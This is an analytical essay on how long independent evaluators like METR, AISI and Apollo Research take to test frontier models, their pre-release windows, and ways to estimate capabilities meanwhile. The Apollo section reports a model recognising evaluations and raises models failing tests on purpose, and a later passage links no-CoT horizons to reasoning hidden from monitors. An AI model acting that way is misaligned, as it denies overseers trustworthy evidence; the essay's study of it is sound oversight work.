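Suppose a single team tests one model at a time and needs two weeks for each, so it can finish two evaluations every four weeks. Suppose also that developers release three models worth testing every four weeks. This is roughly what happened in early 2026, if a model is worth testing when it at least matches GPT-5. Epoch AI's list has at least 18 models from the first half of the year that matched or exceeded GPT-5's score.

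Developers release three models every four weeks, and the team takes two weeks to evaluate each one, so the backlog grows by one model every four weeks. After 24 weeks, developers have released 18 models, the team has tested 12, and six are waiting. A model released then waits 12 weeks for testing to begin and gets its result 14 weeks after its release.

The team can avoid this by skipping a third of the models. Each remaining evaluation can then start soon after release, and the lag stays close to two weeks, but coverage falls to two-thirds. Lag and coverage therefore need to be considered together, because an evaluator's median lag can be short because it skips many models or long because it tries to test everything.

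METR's output was a little below that of the imaginary team. Between 19 November 2025 and 8 May 2026, it added ten new models to its log in just over 24 weeks, or about 1.6 every four weeks. The log includes four of the 18 strong models from the first half of 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. METR never set out to test all 18, so the other 14 are not all part of a backlog.

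METR also re-estimated 14 earlier models in those months using its enlarged task suite. If each took only one team-week, the 14 together would have taken as much time as seven new evaluations in the example. Improving a task suite therefore adds to the backlog at first, even if it makes later results more reliable.

Taking staff away has the same effect as adding releases. METR's stay at Anthropic lasted about 11 weeks, according to Infobae's dates. If the single team in the example left for that long, it would return to about eight new models, which would take 16 weeks to test. METR is larger than one team, so it probably lost a smaller share of its capacity.

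### Why bunched releases cause delays

Even an evaluator with enough capacity on average will have long lags if releases come in bunches. Suppose the same team has to test eight models in 20 weeks. The tests take 16 weeks, so the team has four weeks to spare.

If a team evaluates one model at a time, takes two weeks for each, and faces eight releases spread evenly over 20 weeks, a new model arrives every two and a half weeks. The team finishes each one before the next arrives, and every result comes two weeks after release. If instead four models arrive on the first day and four more ten weeks later, the results in each group come two, four, six and eight weeks after release. The average lag rises from two weeks to five, although the team does the same amount of work and is idle for the same number of weeks.

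Queueing theory gives the average for releases at random times. If a team is busy for a share ρ of its time and each evaluation takes w weeks, the average lag is:

w + ρw / (2(1 − ρ))

With two-week evaluations, the lag is three weeks when the team is busy half the time, six weeks at 80% and eleven weeks at 90%. It rises steeply near full capacity because the team has little spare time to catch up after a busy month. An evaluator that wants prompt results must therefore sometimes leave staff idle or give them other work they can drop at short notice, both of which are hard for a small nonprofit to plan for.

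Real releases are probably less evenly spread than random ones, since developers respond to each other. In April 2026, six developers released major models within nine days:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April;
- xAI released the Grok 4.3 beta on 17 April;
- Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, and Alibaba a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, on 20 April;
- OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April;
- DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 24 April.

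The team in the example would have needed 12 weeks to test these six models, until about the second week of July. By then, Anthropic alone had released two more. All three models that METR listed as lacking a time horizon were released in those nine days.

The example is simpler than METR's real work. METR can test models in parallel, as it apparently did with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which share a release date and a log date. It also doesn't test models strictly in order of release. It published on Claude Opus 4.5 before Gemini 3 Pro, and on GPT-5.4 before Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the Google model was older each time. A model can therefore wait even when the evaluator has capacity, because the evaluator tests a newer one first.

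### Counts from other evaluators

CAISI, the US government's evaluator, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. AISI, its British counterpart, reported evaluating more than 30 models by the end of 2025, about two years after it began. If CAISI's count starts with its predecessor's agreements in August 2024, both bodies averaged between one and two a month. The log of METR, a small organisation, shows about the same rate from November 2025 to May 2026.

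The three may do different amounts of work, since an evaluation has no standard size. METR produces one time horizon per model, but a government evaluator may run separate tests of whether the same model can help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons, and could count these as one evaluation or two. It could also count an early checkpoint and the released version separately.

The number of evaluations depends on whether each setting of a model is counted separately. Epoch AI's list, for example, includes Claude Opus 4.6 in at least five settings, which differ mainly in how much the model may reason before it answers. All five share one score on the Capabilities Index.

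Epoch covers many more models than METR does. When it published its analysis of leading models in mid-2026, its index included 168 models released since January 2023. Its list also contains "pre-release" versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so Epoch apparently obtained results for some models before the public could use them.

Epoch doesn't have to run every test itself, because it combines its own benchmark runs with scores from independent leaderboards and developers. Most benchmarks can also be scored automatically, without the human review that METR needs. Epoch can therefore cover more models for the same effort, but its index scores are not independent measurements in the same sense as METR's time horizons. Epoch acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, and it uses its own runs and the leaderboards to reduce that bias.

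The evaluators differ most in how much they publish. Every result in METR's log is public, while CAISI has released only a small share of its evaluations in full. Unpublished evaluations may help developers and the government, but they don't shorten the publication lag.

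## How much time do evaluators get before release, and what can they do in it?

METR could publish a result on release day only when the developer had shared the model beforehand. In the documented cases, outside evaluators had between three working days and about three weeks for testing. That is usually enough time to run existing tests but seldom to develop new ones.

### Documented windows

Developers and evaluators disclose irregularly how long evaluators get before release, often in a single sentence of a system card or evaluation report. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these disclosures for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so some entries may be wrong. At least two match other sources. METR's report on GPT-5 also says that METR got access four weeks before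 release. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives the same date as miclchen's list for AISI's first access to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The table adds two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Its last column counts weekdays and ignores public holidays.

| Model | Evaluator | First access to release | Time for testing | Weekdays of testing |
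|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | METR | 15 days | 28 August to 9 September 2024 | 9 |
| o1-preview | METR | 9 days | 3 to 9 September 2024 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Not stated | Mostly one week | About 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | Not stated | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks | About 15 |
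| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | 7 days | A week or less | At most 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 15 days | Two weeks | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 11 days | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | Not stated | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | Not stated | Three working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | Not stated | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Not stated | Not stated |
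| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 21 days | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Not stated | 10 business days | 10 |

Nine of the 14 testing periods with a stated length lasted six weekdays or fewer, and the longest lasted about 15. METR published its evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet 39 days after the model's release, so part of its week of testing may have taken place after the launch. The two figures for the length of the o3 and o4-mini testing period match if OpenAI counted working days.

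Evaluators can't use the whole window for testing, because developers need findings before launch day to act on them or include them in the system card. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days and finished two weeks before the release. METR ended its tests of the o1 models three days before their release. It delivered preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before that model's release, and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. Even within the testing period, much of the time may go to other work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 mentions "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, within CAISI's one-week window.

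Some earlier models had a longer period of outside testing. OpenAI's red-teamers worked with versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch. But OpenAI does not state how long any individual red-teamer had access, so this period isn't comparable with METR's three weeks on GPT-5.

### Windows that nobody has disclosed

The list includes only models whose access times are public, so it may not represent normal practice. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, which is consistent with the time METR spent testing. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4.

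The xAI figure is longer than any in the table. It also conflicts with Charnock and colleagues, who concluded from public information that no frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. Neither Google nor xAI named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them what they did with the time. Each figure is also the company's maximum, and other evaluators of the same model may have had less. The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

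Testing windows may have become shorter in 2026. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table only partly supports this. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week in September 2025 to three working days in February 2026, but METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, about twice what it had with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The testers may have been describing windows that nobody has disclosed.

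It is unclear when the pre-release window for GPT-5.6 Sol ended, because OpenAI planned to release the model in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began with a limited preview for a small group of partners on 26 June, at the US government's request. It planned to make the model generally available in the following weeks. METR published its evaluation on the day of the preview but did not state how long it had worked on the model.

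### Twenty business days

Two documents give at least 20 business days as a benchmark. The first is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its Appendix 3.4, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, asks companies that sign the code to give evaluators enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. As an example, the appendix describes "at least 20 business days" as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

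The code introduces the 20-day period with "For example" and applies it to "most" risks and methods. This is softer than the wording of Charnock and colleagues, who write at one point that the code "requires" the period.

The second document is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio. AEF-1, as quoted by miclchen, says that 20 business days or more "are often necessary" to carry out the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems". This is narrower than the EU text because it covers only new kinds of system, and even for those it says only that this much time is often needed.

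Both texts therefore leave room for a shorter window when a model is a small update. METR (2026) had ten days, half the benchmark period, for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic describes as an upgrade to Claude Opus 5. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found moderate improvements over Claude Fable 5.1 and no sudden jump, so the shorter window may have been defensible. But a developer has to set the window before the outside results arrive, so it must judge from its own tests how novel the model is. An independent evaluation is supposed to check that judgement.

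The code also lets a developer skip external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on general and risk-related benchmarks must not exceed the older model's, apart from small increases that add no material risk, so a model that sets a new record would seldom qualify. A developer may also skip external evaluation if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then account for the added uncertainty.

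GPT-5 comes closest to the recommended 20 working days. METR first got access on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 weekdays before the release, and used about 15 of them for its evaluation. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the recommended period.

An older plan of AISI's helps to explain what 20 days would allow. In its account of its first year, AISI described three tiers of testing:

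- Light tests are automated. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests add manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests use full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials of whether people do a task better with the model's help. They can take several weeks.

If evaluators run the tiers one after another, the first two take two to four weeks. Twenty business days would normally cover both but leave little or no time for the third. In three days, AISI could have run light tests but probably would not have finished its checks and report. AISI described these tiers before February 2025 as a work in progress, and may have automated more of the work since.

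### What evaluators could get besides time

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access into three parts: access to the model itself, information about it, and time.

Most evaluators get black-box access to the model. White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change the model's internal workings. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include fine-tuning the model on the evaluator's own data or seeing log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word or part of a word. Information covers the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards.

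The paper combines these into three access levels, which its authors believe correspond to the standards in the EU code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a version without safety training | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

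Even the lowest level, AL1, calls for 20 business days, which is longer than nearly every documented window. Charnock and colleagues are inconsistent about whether 20 days is enough for evaluators to design and debug their own methods. In one passage they expect it to be, but in another they write that evaluators at AL1 lack the time.

Better access can make up for some lost time. To measure how often a model gives a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question, an evaluator with black-box access has to ask many times and count. With log-probabilities, it can read the chance of each answer from a single response. Log-probabilities help much less with long tasks, where success depends on the whole sequence of hundreds of steps.

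Giving evaluators more information also helps only if they have time to read it. An evaluator with five days can do little with a developer's full internal reports and transcripts.

A short evaluation can draw on a longer one, as METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it also examined whether modest further development of that model could become dangerous, and concluded that this was unlikely. Three months later, METR had two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement, with an estimated time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. It also found no critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives, which an ordinary user could not have checked. This approach saves time, but it works only while each new model is a modest step from one that evaluators have studied in depth.

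### How a short window leads to a false negative

Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat failed runs. Evaluators can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but these tend to reveal only obvious capabilities.

The loss of repeated runs is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If an evaluator runs the task ten times, there is a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that every run will fail. If a fault spoils half the runs, that chance rises to 77%. With 60 runs, it would be 5%. An attacker who can try 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

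*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives an example of how pressure can lead a developer to report fewer test runs than planned. The developer plans ten runs, but three fail because of infrastructure problems. Everyone else is ready to launch, so staff report on five runs and don't repeat the test. Outside evaluators with a fixed deadline face the same choice, and they can't postpone the launch.

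A poor scaffold can make evaluators even more likely to miss a capability. If the model often misuses the evaluator's tools, its success rate might fall from 5% to 1%. Even with 60 runs, the evaluator would then miss the capability 55% of the time. Extra runs help less than spending days studying the failures and adapting the scaffold.

Testing in tiers can make the error worse. AISI planned to start its more intensive tests when the quick ones produced concerning or surprising results. If the quick tests miss a capability, nothing prompts the deeper tests that might have found it. AISI warned against strong claims based on automated tests alone, but evaluators with a very short window may have time for little else.

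New tests can take a lot of preparation, and they matter most for the strongest models, which do well on existing ones. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his firm had received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. He would have to buy information about these vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. No evaluator could start such a project when access begins and finish it a week later.

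In an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that it called "preliminary", METR concentrated on whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research and did not assess alignment. It used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to assess. According to Diario TI, METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, partly because it made mistakes on long tasks that a human specialist would probably avoid. Five well-chosen tasks can support a broad judgement like this, but an evaluator using them could easily miss a skill that none of them requires.

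A short window can also cause false alarms. An evaluator that sees one surprising success may have no time to check whether the model cheated or the scoring failed.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 might deceive its developer or users, but decided that it could not give a useful answer in the time it had. According to miclchen, Apollo received a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. That left eight weekdays before the launch, counting 26 January, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest.

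Apollo would have needed new experiments, probably in part because the model recognised tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement that the model could often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when it didn't say so. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators then need a more convincing test, or another way to see what the model would do unobserved, rather than another run of the same test.

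Apollo expected these experiments to take "a significant amount of time". Anthropic reported in the system card that Apollo had therefore decided "to not provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 at this stage". Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

Twenty business days from 26 January would have ended on 20 February. To give Apollo that long without postponing the launch, Anthropic would have had to share a checkpoint by 8 January, more than two weeks earlier than it did. Apollo did not estimate how much time it needed, so even twenty business days might have been too few.

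By declining, Apollo avoided giving false reassurance. Many readers would have taken a report of no deception as evidence of safety, even though the model might have behaved well only because it recognised the test. But the public still learned nothing from Apollo about whether the model was deceptive.

The case concerns what a model tends to do, which is harder to test quickly than what it can do. A model that solves a hard programming task has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. But capability evaluators may eventually need similar experiments if they suspect that models fail on purpose.

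Apollo and AISI had also evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 under time pressure the previous September. Anthropic acknowledged the "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround."

### Shared access and unfinished models

Evaluators may also be unable to use all the days they get. Researchers told Axios that several testers often share one connection to the model, which accepts a limited number of requests, so they soon reach the limit and can't run large evaluations before the release. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that their evaluators had higher limits than customers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported no limits.

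Rate limits can make an evaluation take much longer. Suppose an evaluator could finish 1,000 runs in a day without a limit. With a cap of 100 runs a day, it needs ten days. If three evaluators with 1,000 runs each share that cap equally, each needs 30 days, which is longer than any window in the table. Readers can therefore learn little from a window's length about how much testing it allowed unless the limits are also public.

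Evaluators may also test an unfinished model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, AISI an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

Testing an early checkpoint can reveal a dangerous capability, which further training is unlikely to remove by accident. However, the released model may pass capability tests that the checkpoint failed. Results on safeguards can change in either direction, since developers often adjust refusals and filters shortly before launch.

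Evaluators and developers have some ways to reduce this problem. SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to the public release, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside evaluators gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce these findings and compared them with its own tests of the early and final versions. This can show whether a finding still holds, but the public has to trust the developer's comparison.

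### Access by invitation

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access to unreleased models is voluntary. He thinks this dependence leads to both short windows and limited access.

If he is right, public complaints will understate the problem. An evaluator may fear that criticising a company's short window will mean less time, or no access, for the next model. SecureBio tries to limit this risk by applying the same rules to every company. It discloses its access window in its reports, states when access was insufficient, and does not let developers remove unfavourable findings. A developer may find it harder to take offence at a disclosure that does not single it out.

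Developers also influence how the public learns about the results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say on which evaluator findings appear in its system cards. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and writes the reports itself. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Short summaries can make a limited evaluation look more conclusive than it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing the company's researchers and adds that external testing was "consistent with this determination". METR's findings are consistent with that conclusion, but METR had stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The executive summary does not mention this. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude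 Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design as testers.

METR acknowledges these limits and advises readers not to interpret its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight" that the public can rely on. It still supports such voluntary arrangements because they let developers and evaluators work out the practical details of outside testing without the friction of formal oversight.

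### What longer windows cost developers

Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards. An expert can infer details of a model's design from its log-probabilities, and a version that doesn't refuse requests could help a malicious insider plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

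These risks depend more on the kind of access than on its length. Four weeks of black-box access reveal little more about a model's internal design than one week does, but the longer period gives people more opportunity to misuse the model or leak launch plans. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risk with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms for reading documents. Other industries use such measures, but the paper doesn't test how well they would work for frontier models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations.

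Staff time is a more direct burden of a long window. Engineers have to keep an unfinished model running, answer evaluators' questions and fix access problems in the busiest weeks before a launch. A single contact person and standard terms would save some of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can support assessments of both capabilities and safeguards, but only "where appropriate". Developers have not published figures for the staff time involved, so outsiders can't tell how much of an obstacle it is.

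The release schedule is probably the hardest constraint. Twenty business days is four weeks, more than half of the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic had given Apollo 20 business days with the second checkpoint before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the launch would have come after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February.

A developer can avoid most of that delay by sharing a checkpoint while its own staff are still finishing the model. Evaluators then get more time, but the checkpoint may differ more from the released model. They could spend most of the period testing the early checkpoint, then repeat their most important tests on the final one. The developer would still have to finish the model several days before launch and leave it unchanged while evaluators repeated those tests.

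## What can be known about a model while its result is missing?

Anyone who has to judge a new model before METR publishes can estimate its time horizon from other benchmarks, extend the trend of earlier models, or rely on the developer's own results. Outsiders can later check the first two methods against METR's figures, but the developer's results are much harder for them to check.

### Estimates from other benchmarks

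Developers publish many benchmark scores on the day they release a model. In February 2026, a forum author used such scores to forecast the time horizons METR would report for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, in the 15 days between the models' release and METR's results.

The author started from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model at the same time, so a model gets a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. The author added four recent benchmarks and fitted the statistical model to ten that test agentic work or difficult reasoning. The author then fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using eight models that METR had already measured. The line matched GPT-5.2 and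 Claude Opus 4.5 very well, but both were among the eight models used to fit it.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the line gave a horizon close to 8.7 hours, the average guess of the author's Twitter followers. For Claude Opus 4.6, it gave one far above their average guess of 7.9 hours. The author distrusted the second result because it came largely from a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Anthropic had published that score but none for SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and developers tend to publish the scores that make their models look good. The two models scored 65% and 63% on the only benchmark they had in common. The author settled on about 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 8.7 for Claude Opus 4.6.

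Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding this one model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro harder, which put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked highest, at 11 hours.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered this to 12 after correcting its regularisation error in March. The author's forecast of 8.7 hours was 40% below the first figure and 28% below the second. The forecast for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 hours, 72% above METR's 6.4. The author had fitted the line to METR's uncorrected values, which explains part of that overestimate. Metavert's list of METR's values omits GPT-5.3-Codex, so there is no figure to compare with that model's forecast.

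The forecast also ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro above Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.6 has the longer 50% horizon in METR's results. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the longer 80% horizon, at 90 minutes against 70, and a single ability score can't represent a ranking that changes with the success rate.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a simpler rule of thumb, in which five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The result depends on which benchmarks go into the index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a 164. By the rule, Astra's horizon should be about 1.3 times as long. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, which would make Astra's horizon two-thirds as long. METR's tasks are mostly software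 tasks, so the second comparison may be more relevant, although the rule comes from the overall index.

### A different kind of horizon for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, outside researchers tried to measure a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra themselves. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. "No-CoT" is short for "no chain of thought", which means the researchers told the model to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

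The researchers used 37 benchmarks and, like METR, expressed task difficulty as the time a person needs. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so there were too few hard tasks to find the point where its success rate falls to half. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the median estimate of that point was 7.2 hours, with an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit.

To get a usable figure, they invented ten benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This cut their main estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. With only three invented benchmarks, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median was 43 minutes. When a reader questioned the assumption, one researcher replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku, but conceded that the approach was "not super principled".

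Even an exact no-CoT horizon would not replace METR's figure, because METR lets a model reason in writing, use tools and correct its mistakes over many steps. The work-week tasks that Faisal credits to Astra are more than 100 times as long as the 19-minute estimate. The no-CoT horizon is still useful because it indicates how much a model could work out without leaving written reasoning for a monitor to read.

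### Extending the trend

METR finds that the time horizon of the best models grows exponentially. If it doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a lag of L days.

The table applies this to the median lag for models that METR tested after release (36 days), the longest lag in its log (77 days), and the time GPT-5.5 had gone without a result by 13 August 2026 (112 days).

| Doubling time | 36 days | 77 days | 112 days |
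|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.32 | 1.82 | 2.39 |
| 122 days (four months) | 1.23 | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| 158 days | 1.17 | 1.40 | 1.63 |

The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of Kwa and colleagues' study, puts it at about seven months for the period since 2019. For the period since 2024, METR calculated 109 days with its old task suite and 89 with the enlarged one. Metavert reports a more recent fit of 129 days since 2023, with a confidence interval from 104 to 158.

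For most of these lags, the drift is small compared with other sources of error. At a four-month doubling time, the frontier moves by 55% in 77 days. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by the same percentage when the task suite changed.

The formula describes the best model available at each date, and a new model may be well above or below the value it gives. The next table starts from METR's corrected figure of 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, the leading model before Claude Opus 4.6, and uses an assumed doubling time of four months.

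| Model | Days after GPT-5.2 | Extrapolated horizon | Forum forecast | METR's value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 8.1 hours | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 8.8 hours | 11 hours | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 9.5 hours | None | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) |

Extrapolating from one earlier measurement and the time elapsed since then did about as well here as a statistical model using ten benchmarks. Extrapolation was closer than the statistical model for Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly further off for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.4 it was 67% too high, because METR found no improvement over GPT-5.2. But three models are a small test, and METR's measurements are too imprecise to prove any of the five forecasts wrong, since all five lie within its confidence intervals.

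Over longer periods, the choice of doubling time matters more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), writing as a METR employee, describes a forecast she had made in mid-January. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and put her 80th percentile at about 40. By early March, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought the forecast was much too conservative. If the work week in Faisal's account means 40 hours, the frontier had reached her 80th percentile by November.

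The no-CoT researchers also underestimated the pace. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, their estimate for Astra was already above 7 minutes.

### A safety margin and its error

A developer or regulator can use the formula to adjust for the age of a measurement. In an invented example, a policy requires stronger protections once models reach a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last measured model had a horizon of 12 hours, six months have passed, and horizons double every four months. The frontier horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.83, to about 34 hours. It is still below the threshold but, at that rate, will cross it in about a month.

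By the same calculation, if the latest measurement may be six months old, the developer should treat a measured horizon of 14 hours (40 divided by 2.83) as if it had reached the 40-hour threshold.

The error in the original measurement is much larger than this margin. According to Metavert, METR's Frontier Risk Report put the public frontier in early 2026 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 61 hours. If the true figure was 5 hours, the frontier reaches 14 hours after six months, and the threshold is another six months away. If it was 61 hours, the frontier reaches 173 hours after six months, and the model had already passed the threshold before anyone measured it.

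Uncertainty about the doubling time matters less in this example. From a starting point of 12 hours, a doubling time of 158 days gives 27 hours after six months, and a doubling time of 89 days gives 50 hours. The delay multiplies the horizon by less than three, but the top of the measurement's interval is 12 times the bottom. For a threshold set in hours, a more precise measurement would help more than a faster one.

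Comparisons between models are more reliable than estimates for a single model, because the models are tested on largely the same tasks and their estimates share some of the error. Timothy Lee thinks Claude Opus 4.6 is clearly better than its predecessors, but that it is unclear by how much. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A policy based on whether a new model is clearly stronger than the last one tested would depend less on the exact number of hours.

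### The developer's own results

Developers have test results for models that nobody outside the company can test. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that one of METR's main pieces of evidence at Anthropic was a record of test scores for every model the company had built, including three internal ones stronger than any public model. The scores began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025.

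Data on unreleased models can change an estimate. Infobae reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up in the company's progress at 1.7 times. METR calculated 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The two figures are compatible, but someone who read only the system card would have seen the older, lower one.

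Outsiders can also combine a developer's data with METR's trend. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is close to the work week in METR's November update. Because Anthropic calculates the index itself, outsiders can check Todd's conversion but not all the scores behind it.

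METR saw far more, but its public report leaves out most of the key evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help competitors.

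METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing the evidence in full would not have settled every question, but it would have let other experts argue for a different interpretation. Instead, they have to trust METR's judgement on points such as its estimate that AI use caused about 80% of the speed-up.

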